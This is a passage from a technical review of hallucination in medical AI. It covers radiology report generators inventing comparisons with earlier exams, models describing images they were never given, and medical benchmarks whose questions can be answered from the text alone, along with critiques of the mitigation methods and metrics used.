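There is little direct evidence of this in report generators. The contextual shortcuts in *SHOVIR*, where hiding one disease removed another from the report, fit this account. In *HalluCXR*, four of the six models hallucinated more often on films with exactly one finding than on films with several, which would be expected if they added findings that usually occur with the one present. But the comparison is weak, because a film with one finding has eleven others a model could invent, and a film with several has fewer. A more informative test would compare how often models fabricate atelectasis on films with an effusion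 but no atelectasis and on films with neither.

### When rarity hardly matters

In a text-only study, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect of frequency. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 phrases from 68 hospital discharge summaries and asked for the matching codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. They counted a code as hallucinated if it did not exist in the catalogue. When they marked the phrases to be coded, 13.57% to 19.34% of the codes were hallucinated.

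Born and colleagues used 100,000 discharge summaries to estimate how common each concept is, then compared this with how often the models invented a code for it. The models hallucinated more on rarer concepts, but the correlation was weak (−0.0386), and frequency accounted for about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself made no detectable difference.

This result is a reason not to assume that rare terms are always risky, but it is less relevant to radiology than it first seems, because the task is to recall an arbitrary string of digits. The phrases that produced the most invented codes were mostly blood-test abbreviations such as MCV and RDW, which are common in clinical notes but seldom appear next to their codes. The relevant frequency for such a task is how often the phrase and code appear together, which can't be measured from the discharge summaries. The summaries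 were also not the models' training data.

Born and colleagues' definition of hallucination also excludes real codes given for the wrong disease, which are the closest equivalent of a fabricated finding. Frequency might affect these errors, and the models chose the correct code for only 29.83% to 45.31% of the marked phrases. A plain correlation also depends heavily on a few very common concepts when most are rare, so a rank correlation could give a different result. More specific concepts, which are probably rarer in training text, did produce somewhat more invented codes (a correlation of 0.09).

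Jung and Gonen (June 2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, reached a different conclusion using questions that call for an explanation instead of a code. They invented more than 60,000 plausible terms, including about 30,000 medical ones such as "levamisole dermatitis", and counted a response as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer. They conclude that models treat invented concepts much like rare real ones and hallucinate more on both. Six open models hallucinated in 16.2% of cases when asked whether a term existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. A request to describe the findings on a film resembles the second question, because it presupposes that there are findings.

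### Facts that appear only once

There is also a mathematical argument that rarity makes some hallucination unavoidable. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a calibrated language model produces falsehoods, even when its training data contain no errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) develops the argument using the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Birthdays are a convenient example:

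- Suppose that a training set contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone who appears only once. A standard estimate, due to Good and Turing, then puts the chance that the next statement concerns someone new at about 200/1,000, or 20%.
- A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen.
- For each new person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and nothing in the data separates them. Nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

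The hallucination rate is therefore close to the singleton rate. *Innovation* (2026) restates the earlier bound in terms of the total probability of everything missing from the training data. The restated bound has an error term that grows with the size of the training set and shrinks as the number of unseen statements rises, so the bound guarantees nothing if the training set is large enough.

This argument does not apply to most findings on a chest film. A fracture in a new patient resembles fractures in earlier patients, so the model has evidence about a case it has never seen, whereas a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's. The labels are not singletons either. Fractures appear in only 2.6% of RadTex's 222,750 training reports, but that is still about 5,800 reports. The calibrated model in the decoding example fabricates findings because the film is ambiguous, and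 a clearer film or a better encoder would reduce those errors.

The bound also assumes that the model samples from its calibrated probabilities. A report generator that always writes the most likely word can avoid some false statements about rare findings by never mentioning them, but this leads to the omissions already described.

The argument applies better to the parts of a report that the film does not determine. The date of an operation, the name of the doctor who took a phone call about the result, and the size of a nodule last year are specific to one patient. Many such details appear only once in the training reports, and the model cannot infer them from a new film.

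## Reports that mention earlier examinations the model never saw

A model also can't infer from a new X-ray how it compares with an earlier one. A radiologist who writes "heart size is unchanged" usually has the previous X-ray on the screen. Developers have often paired that sentence with only the current X-ray in training, so the model learns to write comparisons without seeing the earlier image.

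Comparisons with earlier examinations are very common in MIMIC-CXR. The dataset has about 3.5 examinations per patient, so at least 71% of its examinations follow an earlier one for the same patient. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) found that 76.3% of the reports contain at least one of 18 words linked to comparison, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "stable". This figure probably slightly overstates how many reports make comparisons, because "change" also occurs in phrases like "degenerative changes in the spine".

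If three-quarters of the training reports contain a comparison and nothing in the input indicates which ones, a model minimizes cross-entropy by giving a comparison a probability of 75%. The image does give some hints. Wires from old heart surgery, for example, suggest that the patient has had X-rays before. But the image can't show whether an effusion has grown since last week, so the model uses the most common wording. "Unchanged" appears in 28.5% of the reports and "worse" in 7.5%, so a false comparison is more likely to be reassuring.

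Sentences about earlier examinations the model never saw are hallucinations even when they happen to be true, because the model had no evidence for them. They can also hide a finding, as when "Cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell a doctor whether the heart is enlarged.

### Deleting the comparisons from the training reports

Ramesh and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning the MIMIC-CXR reports. In one, a classifier flagged sentences that referred to earlier examinations and GPT-3 rewrote them. In the other, a program called GILBERT labelled each word "keep" or "remove" and deleted those labelled "remove". GILBERT's edits matched human edits better (an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.56), although the test used only about 20 reports. It was also cheaper, so the team ran it on the whole dataset. This cut the number of comparison words by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074.

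Neither method can fully repair a sentence such as "heart size is stable", because both use only the text, which doesn't show whether the heart was large or normal. For the test set, a radiologist and two medical students edited the reports by hand and replaced such sentences with a description of the heart's current state.

The team then retrained CXR-RePaiR, a system that assembles a report from existing sentences that best match the film. Its scores rose slightly on every measure, with the best BERTScore going from 0.229 to 0.235. The reference reports no longer contained comparisons either, so a system could score higher by returning fewer of them, even if its diagnoses were no better. A retrieval system can also only return sentences from its collection, so removing comparisons from the collection reduces false ones whatever the model has learned.

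RadTex generates its own sentences, so it is a better test. Quigley and colleagues found references to earlier examinations in 43.0% of its reports. They then deleted every training sentence containing "prior" or "compar" and retrained the model from scratch. Hallucinated references fell by 99.8%, to fewer than one report in 1,000 if the reduction applies to the share of reports. The CheXpert F1 score fell by 4.0%.

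That drawback probably comes from deleting whole sentences. A sentence that reports more haze at the base of the right lung than on an earlier film also teaches the model what pneumonia looks like. Once it is deleted, the report may no longer mention pneumonia that the film still shows. But the comparisons had apparently not helped the image encoder represent disease, since a classifier trained on its output had an AUC of 0.787 before the deletion and 0.793 after.

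The 99.8% figure covers only hallucinations that a word search could find, because Quigley and colleagues used the same search to choose sentences for deletion and to count hallucinations. The search missed "stable" and "residual", and a sample report from the final model describes "stable" contours and a "residual" effusion. One sample can't establish a rate, but it fits the proposed mechanism, since the model stopped producing the wording that the team deleted from its training data and could still produce wording that remained there.

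### Training the model to prefer reports without comparisons

Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, corrected a model that had already learned to mention earlier examinations. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. To make the pairs, they had GPT-4 edit the comparisons out of 19,806 MIMIC-CXR reports line by line. For example, GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", and it deleted lines that contained nothing definite about the current film. The edited report was the preferred response and the original was the rejected one.

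The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) ] )

Here x is the film and any accompanying text, y₊ is the edited report and y₋ is the original. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a report, and π₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy made before this training began. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the difference. The two models are identical at the start, so the loss is 0.693. If the model then doubles the probability of the edited report and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.626. Ordinary fine-tuning on the edited reports would only raise the probability of y₊, whereas DPO also rewards the model for lowering the probability of y₋.

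Most lines are the same in both reports, and many in the rejected report are correct, so Banerjee and colleagues also tried giving the unaltered lines half weight or no weight. The first two columns of results below come from a word search on 1,383 test cases. The last column comes from a radiologist or radiology resident, who read each model's reports on 33 cases without knowing which model wrote them.

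| Training after the initial stage | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| DPO, unaltered lines at half weight | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| DPO, altered lines only | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

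The half-weight version removed the most comparisons, but 28 of its 33 reports had a major error, compared with 21 for the original model. That sample is small, but RadGraph-F1, an automatic measure of how well the clinical content matches the radiologist's report, also fell from 0.201 to 0.175. The other two DPO versions scored 0.194 and 0.197, close to the original model, and look like the better choice.

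Ordinary fine-tuning had the best RadGraph-F1 score, 0.260, but removed almost none of the comparisons. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked it. Scoring against radiologists' original reports can also reward unsupported comparisons directly, because those reports contain real comparisons. The original model scored 0.007 higher than the equal-weight DPO version against the original reports and 0.001 lower against the edited ones, though neither difference was statistically significant.

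Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the fine-tuning result that better data alone can't remove the hallucinations. This seems to contradict the RadTex experiment, but GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references from their training reports, leaving an estimated 23,169 lines with a comparison, or 1.17 per report. The fine-tuned model wrote 1.28 such lines per report, so it had learned to make comparisons about as often as they appeared in its training data. DPO can do better with the same imperfect edits because a comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both the original and the edited report, so its effects on the loss roughly cancel.

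### Why the evidence is clear for comparisons but not for diagnoses

The RadTex experiment is unusually direct evidence that dataset bias causes a hallucination. Quigley and colleagues could recognise many of the biased sentences by their wording, delete them and retrain the model on the same films. They could also recognise the hallucination without looking at a film, because a model given only one examination has no basis for comparing it with an earlier one. Fabricated effusions are harder to count, since radiologists may disagree about whether a film shows one.

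Deleting diagnoses from the training reports, as was done with comparisons, would not work. "There is a left pleural effusion" is right for some films and wrong for others, so a model trained without such sentences would omit real effusions instead of inventing them. A false diagnosis may also come from a drain on the film, a skewed prior probability or an ambiguous shadow, and removing comparisons fixes none of these. After the deletion, RadTex's precision still rose with the frequency of a finding, and none of the DPO versions had fewer major errors than the original model. Changing "the effusion has increased" to "there is an effusion" removes the false comparison but leaves the effusion in the report, even if the patient doesn't have one.

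### Giving the model the earlier examination

Deleting comparisons from training reports is a poor solution for a hospital that wants to know whether a patient is getting better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, argue that a model trained this way can't make a valid comparison when the earlier film is available. They instead adjust the model's internal state while it writes, and a hospital could switch this adjustment off for patients with earlier films. On MIMIC-CXR, the adjustment lowered a classifier's score for false comparisons from 0.237 to 0.189. This effect is much smaller than RadTex's, though the two measures differ. *LLM-RG4* (2024) also criticizes the loss of information and proposes training reports that match whichever inputs the model receives.

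*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft model that can use earlier examinations. It takes the current frontal film and, where they exist, the side view, the previous frontal film and the previous report. It also takes the sections of the current report that state why the doctor ordered the examination, how the hospital took the films and what the radiologist compared them with. About 64% of its MIMIC-CXR training examples include a previous examination. The model therefore trains on cases with and without one, and can learn that reports contain comparisons when there is an earlier examination.

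To test this, the team used 2,181 cases that had an earlier examination. A version trained without the earlier examination or the comparison section mentioned comparisons at close to the dataset's background rate of 75%, as expected from the cross-entropy argument. When the team withheld the same inputs from the full model only at test time, the model mentioned comparisons significantly less often.

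The result was the same for the side view, which about 36% of the radiologists' reports mention. A version of the model trained without the side view and the technique section referred to a side view at close to that rate. The full model did so in only 5.1% of reports when the team withheld both. In each case, the model hallucinated a missing input less often mostly because its training included examples of reports without that input.

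A model that has an earlier film can still make a wrong comparison. The test checked only whether a report mentioned a change, not whether the change had happened. Bannur and colleagues suspect that their model underuses the extra images and relies on shortcuts in the text sections. It could, for example, copy "small left effusion" from the previous report and add "unchanged" without comparing the two films. Replacing the earlier film while keeping the earlier report would help to test this. If the comparisons stayed the same, they probably came from the text.

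A newer model that didn't receive earlier examinations still had this problem in 2025. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* gives examples from MedGemma-4B, trained without clinical context. In one, the model reported an "interval increase" in fluid around both lungs and a "stable" enlarged heart, although it had no earlier film. These examples don't show how common the problem was.

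The prompt can also encourage a model to mention earlier examinations. *CCD* (2025) shows a clinical section from MIMIC-CXR that refers to earlier X-rays and a side view when the model has only one frontal film. Banerjee and colleagues included the comparison section in their prompts where one was available. Such prompts suggest that an earlier film exists, but the model still has no information about what it showed.

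### Filtering the earlier report

An earlier report can introduce errors of its own, because it may describe disease that has since cleared. Gu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SURE-Med*, filter it before the report generator reads it:

- They split up to two earlier reports into sentences and keep those that describe at least one of 13 abnormalities as present.
- A model trained to match chest films with reports scores how well each sentence fits the current film.
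- The filter drops sentences that score below a threshold. The threshold is higher for a finding that appears in the older report but not in the more recent one.

On MIMIC-CXR, the filter raised the precision of the reported findings from 0.506 to 0.527 and the F1 score from 0.503 to 0.521. A single fixed threshold already reached an F1 of 0.517, so adjusting the threshold contributed little. In one example, the filter removed an outdated mention of a fracture and kept the mention of the patient's support devices, which the system correctly described as unchanged. The baseline described a nonexistent pocket of air and fluid as resolved.

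These scores measure agreement on the diseases present, so they don't show whether false comparisons became rarer. The filter may also make some valid comparisons harder. If an effusion has cleared, the earlier sentence describing it no longer matches today's film, so the filter is likely to drop it. Without that sentence, the model can't report that the effusion has resolved. The filter also discards earlier statements that a finding was absent, such as "no pneumothorax", which the model could use to report a pneumothorax on today's film as new.

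The matching model was also trained on MIMIC-CXR, so it may have learned some of the same image shortcuts. If it associates drains with pneumothorax, it could keep an outdated mention of pneumothorax because the drain is still in place.

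## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

When a model compares the current film with an earlier one it never received, the comparison is easy to recognise as unsupported. Researchers can test answers about the current film in the same way, by withholding it and asking the usual question. Whatever the model then reports about the film is unsupported, and a question it still answers correctly did not require the film.

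People draw three different conclusions from such tests, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that models can solve the questions without images, which can be tested by removing the images. The second is that a model ignored an image it did receive, which removing the image doesn't establish. The third is that the model will hallucinate in a hospital, which also depends on the patients, prompts and software there.

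### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues put together 200 open-ended questions about images, on subjects from chest X-rays to car number plates, and sent them to models without any image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Most models described such details 90% to 100% of the time when the prompt also contained a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a missing chest X-ray, describing clear lungs and no acute abnormality. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

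Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage and distinguish it from a hallucination. They use "hallucination" for unsupported details added to a genuine task, such as an invented citation in an essay. In a mirage, the model invents the input itself, and everything that follows can be consistent with the invention and even correct. A mirage is still a hallucination under the broader definition used for medical models, because a correct statement about an absent film has no more support than a correct guess of "unchanged". The distinction matters for detection because a radiologist can find a fabricated effusion by looking at the film, but a mirage looks like a normal report to anyone who doesn't know that the film was missing.

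The 60% figure depends on how the team counted. GPT-5 graded the replies, checking only whether each one mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other reply counted as a mirage, so the figure may include a few replies that described nothing. The models also reported the missing image more often in their public chat interfaces than through developer APIs. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed that advantage, which is worrying because software could easily send such a line after an upload has failed.

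The invented images tend to show disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a nonexistent chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attack and melanoma, together outnumbered it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) suggests that this happens because images enter training collections when they are noteworthy, and people ask questions when there is something to see. A model that answers as if it had been shown a typical image from its training data will therefore often report disease.

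### How much of a score survives without images

Asadi and colleagues measure how much benchmarks depend on images with a "mirage score", which is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

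This ratio gives credit for luck. Suppose a model gets 80% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right with images and 60% without. It has kept 75% of its score. But a coin would score 50%, so the model was 30 points above chance with images and is only 10 points above chance without them. It has kept a third of the accuracy that needs explaining. In general,

share kept above chance = (A₀ − c) / (A₁ − c)

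where A₀ is the accuracy without images, A₁ the accuracy with images and c the accuracy of random guessing.

This correction can be applied to two of the medical benchmarks, MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (exam questions for specialists), using the number of questions each model answered correctly without images. Questions in both have five options, so c is 20%.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share of score kept | Share kept above chance |
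|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still keep more than half, so the problem is real for those models. Gemini 3 Pro keeps much less. The table also contradicts one of the paper's main claims, that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The table's counts may come from a different run than the claim does. On VQA-RAD, the claim is almost certain to hold because this version of the test has 430 yes-or-no questions. Guessing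 gets about half of them right, so images can add at most the other half.

Random guessing is too low a baseline when the answers are skewed, as they are for SLAKE's questions about abnormalities. A fairer baseline there is the most common answer to each question.

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA dataset, with the images removed. On ReXVQA's private test set, it outscored every frontier model tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the questions.

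This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many answers. It is not evidence of how well radiologists read images, because they had not practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way. It also does not show that the frontier models used these patterns in the wording. Training the same model on the same questions with their images, and comparing the results, would show how much the images add once a model has learned the patterns in the text.

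### Silent removal and an instruction to guess

Benchmark developers often look for flawed questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with silent removal, which deletes the image but leaves the prompt unchanged. In most question categories, GPT-5.1 did worse when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general benchmark with 30 subjects, silent removal gave higher accuracy in 23 subjects, guessing did in five, and the two tied in two. A developer who relies on the guessing prompt will therefore keep many questions that a model can answer without the image.

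The paper infers that GPT-5.1 works in a different mode when it assumes an image exists, and then picks up hidden patterns in the questions. That is possible, but the added instruction also asked for a reason and invited a "best guess", which could have made the model less thorough. Testing one model with one wording can't separate these explanations. The prompts also named the benchmark, and the name alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, so patterns learned from public copies of the questions may also explain part of the result.

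Silently removing images can also hide what a model could answer from the text alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues removed the images from 175 questions in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) image challenge that clinicians agreed needed them. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, because it often refused to answer. Refusing was the right response, but the low score doesn't show how many questions GPT-4o could have answered from the text. Running both tests, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers, would avoid both mistakes.

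The newer models in that study rarely scored so low. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of the 175 questions correctly with images and 37.7% without them, so it kept 38% of its above-chance accuracy when the images were removed. The text of these questions was often little more than "What is the diagnosis?", so the cue probably came from the answer options.

### What the text gives away

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measured separately how much the answer options and the question contribute to a model's score. Models were given different parts of each of 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets. The averages below are for 13 configurations of open models from the Qwen and MedGemma families. Random guessing would score about 22%.

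| What the model receives | Open models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.71% | 32.1% |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 52.3% |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 61.6% |
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 73.3% |

Without images, the open models kept 79% of their above-chance accuracy, so chance explains little of the text-only result. Adding the image raised accuracy by 14.1 points when the models had only the options, and by 8.7 points when they also had the question. The question and the image evidently supply some of the same information, as when the question mentions a fall and the X-ray shows a fracture. Removing an image that repeats the text barely lowers accuracy even if the model can read the image well, so the drop underestimates what a model can get from images.

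Much of the information a model gets from the question is legitimate, since a patient's age and symptoms help a doctor narrow the diagnosis too. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for cues with no medical content, such as a correct option that is longer than the others. The correct option was the longest in 35.3% of questions, against about 22% expected by chance. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite some questions, removing one cue at a time without changing the right answer. Seventeen model configurations then answered the original and edited versions 20 times each.

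| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the correct option specifies a place, direction or similar relation | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options stand out through words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 points |

An edit could lower accuracy by making a wrong option more plausible. The controls make this less likely to explain the effect of the length edits. When GPT-5.6 Sol instead shortened the correct option and left the wrong ones alone, models that saw only the options chose the correct one 6.79 points less often. In 21 cases where the text did not change, the difference was 0.27 points. Experts also judged none of 150 sampled edits invalid. The effect of the length edits varied between models. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points for GPT-5.4, which could be chance, and by 9.3 points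 for MedGemma-27B.

These cues explain only a small part of the text-only score. The correct option was uniquely the longest in 21.6% of questions. If the 6.58-point loss held for all of those, removing the cue everywhere would lower the score by about 1.4 points. The text-only score is 32 points above chance, and most of those points must come from other sources, including medical knowledge, other patterns in the options, and memorised questions.

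Gu and colleagues tested for patterns in the whole set of options by replacing wrong options in the 175 NEJM questions with ones from other questions. They left the correct answer in place.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without images | GPT-5 with images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without images, GPT-5 did no better than guessing once all four wrong options were replaced. The correct diagnosis was still on the list, so GPT-5 had used something about the original combination of options rather than simply recognising the answer to a familiar question. It might have memorised that combination, or the question-writer might have chosen wrong answers that resembled the right one, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. With images, the same change made the questions easier because the new options did not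 fit the picture.

Two other edits in that study are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's accuracy without images from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of only ten questions, and left o4-mini's unchanged. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised GPT-5's score by about five points, which Gu and colleagues interpret as a failure to treat "Unknown" as a valid answer. But even random guessing among the real options would improve from 20% to 25% when their number fell from five to four.

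The accuracy a model loses without images can depend more on the benchmark than on the model. GPT-5 lost 13.3 points on 743 NEJM questions but only 3.7 on 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA*, and GPT-4o lost 29.6 and 1.1 points on the same two sets. Clinicians also rated the *JAMA* questions as mostly answerable from the text. GPT-4o's larger loss on the NEJM questions may partly reflect refusals, so it shouldn't count as evidence that it read images more carefully than GPT-5. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports an even wider range across ten domains, with images adding between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy, so a single average for dependence on images would hide most of the variation.

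### Filtering out the questions that models can answer blind

If some questions don't need their images, an obvious remedy is to remove them. Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean:

- Each model under comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
- The procedure discards every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
- The models then answer the remaining questions with images.

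With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro as the candidates, this removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA and 74.3% of those in MedXpertQA-MM. GPT-5.1 moved just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, but Gemini 3 Pro still came first on both benchmarks.

These removal rates overstate how many questions were flawed. Suppose three models guess independently on a five-option benchmark whose text contains no clues to the answers. At least one model will be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so B-Clean would discard about half of the benchmark even though none of its questions were flawed. The share is somewhat smaller for real models because their guesses overlap. Repeating the test with the options in different orders, and discarding only questions that a model gets right more often than chance, would remove fewer good questions.

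The remaining questions are also unrepresentative. All three models got them wrong without images, so they are more likely to have a mistake in the answer key or wording that points to a wrong answer. On the 240 MicroVQA questions that remained, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering. Even then, a model that often follows misleading text will look worse than it would on a random sample of questions that need the image.

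The 1,000-question set released with *MedQA-MM* raises the same doubt. Wang and colleagues started with 4,432 questions from three of their six sources, selected for difficulty and dependence on the image, and removed or repaired shortcuts.

| What the model receives | Accuracy on the 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Question and options | 5.21% |
| Options only | 12.33% |
| Image, question and options | 26.59% |
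| Image and options | 28.47% |

Random guessing would score between 20% and 26% on the source sets, so questions whose text gives no clue to the answer should produce a text-only score in that range, not 5.21%. A score so far below chance suggests that the selection kept questions that models had already answered wrongly from the text, though refusals could also lower it. If developers keep only the questions that a model failed without the image, that model's text-only score on them will be close to zero whether or not the questions contain shortcuts. A text-only test on models that were not used in the selection would show how much of the improvement is real.

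The score with all the inputs is also a problem. At 26.59%, it is barely above chance, so the set is a poor measure of how well models read images. In a separate review of 70 errors, experts attributed 29 to faults in the question or the data. The models also did slightly better without the question text than with it, as one would expect if the selection favoured misleading text. But misleading text explains only some of the errors. GPT-5.6 Sol judged that the question had interfered with the image evidence in 32 of 300 wrong answers.

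### Giving the model a different image

A model may give the same answer with and without an image even if it uses the image when it is available. If the patient's history and the image both point to pneumonia, a model that uses both will give the same answer as one that reads only the history. *Mirage Probes* (June 2026) therefore treats the comparison between answers with and without an image as an indirect sign of whether the model used the image. A better test is to change the input in one respect, creating a counterfactual input, and check whether the output changes as it should.

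Gu and colleagues tested whether answers depended on the image using 40 NEJM questions. They kept the question and options the same but replaced the image with one that made a different option correct.

| Model | Original image | Replacement image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% | 135.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% | 128.3% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% | 129.2% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | 109.2% |
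| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | 78.3% |

The paper presents the drops in accuracy as evidence that models depend on memorised links between images and answers, but the replacement images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that ignores the image must answer both versions of a question the same way, and the two versions have different correct answers, so its accuracies can't add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it got at least 35% of the questions right in both versions, which it could do only by using the image. With 40 questions, o4-mini's total of 109% is too close to 100% to be strong evidence that it used the image, and GPT-4o's total doesn't show whether it did.

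Zafar, Murali and colleagues (July 2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, use a wider range of images. Besides the real image and no image, they give the model:

- a blank image of uniform grey
- a shuffled image, cut into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and rearranged at random
- a "hard negative", which is a similar image from the collection with a different recorded answer
- a corrupted image, with noise, blur, compression or some parts covered.

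They then define several measures. In the table, Acc is the model's accuracy with a given image, always scored against the answer for the real image.

| Measure | Formula | Better when | If the model ignores the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Reliance Score | Acc(real) − Acc(shuffled) | Higher | 0 |
| Blank Drop | Acc(real) − Acc(blank) | Higher | 0 |
| Hard-Negative Gap | Acc(real) − Acc(hard negative) | Higher | 0 |
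| Image Sensitivity | Share of questions with the same answer for the real and shuffled images | Lower | 1 |
| Visual Benefit Rate | Share right with the real image and wrong with none | Higher | 0 |
| Visual Hallucination Rate | Share wrong with the real image and right with the shuffled one | Lower | 0 |

The Visual Hallucination Rate, in the last row, has a serious flaw. A model that ignores images gives the same answer for the real image and the shuffled one, so it can never be wrong on one and right on the other, and its rate is zero, the best possible value. The rate is therefore meaningless without a measure of whether the model uses images at all. CORAL, which the team trained to respond to changed images, had the lowest rate of the four models compared, but it also kept its answer most often after shuffling.

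A model that relies entirely on the image can also score badly on this measure. Suppose it answers 56.5% of yes-or-no questions correctly and guesses when shuffling makes the image unreadable. It gets 43.5% wrong with the real images, and guessing gets about half of those right after shuffling, so about 22% of all its answers change from wrong to right. These changes are due entirely to chance, although Zafar and colleagues argue that chance is unlikely to produce this pattern in a model that relies on images.

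Researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. One version was trained on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. The researchers tested the models on 400 questions from four medical datasets.

| Model | Real | Shuffled | Blank | None | Visual Hallucination Rate |
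|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.8% | 43.5% | 34.5% | 14.0% |
| Trained further on text | 56.3% | 45.8% | 44.8% | 47.0% | 16.5% |
| Trained further with images | 58.8% | 48.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% | 13.3% |

The version trained with images lost only 4 points when the image was removed, so by that test it depends on images least, despite its training. With a blank grey image, it lost 12.5 points, close to the 13 points that the original model lost. A blank image may lead a model to answer wrongly when it would have answered correctly from the text alone, so a large drop doesn't necessarily show that the model lost visual evidence it needed. The original model, by contrast, does worst with no image. The models' ranking could therefore depend on which condition an evaluator uses.

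Zafar and colleagues also report that replacing the image with a hard negative lowered models' accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. A model that reads the replacement properly should change its answer and so score lower against the original answer. The small drop on medical benchmarks therefore looks like strong evidence that these models, which have up to 7 billion parameters, ignored medical images.

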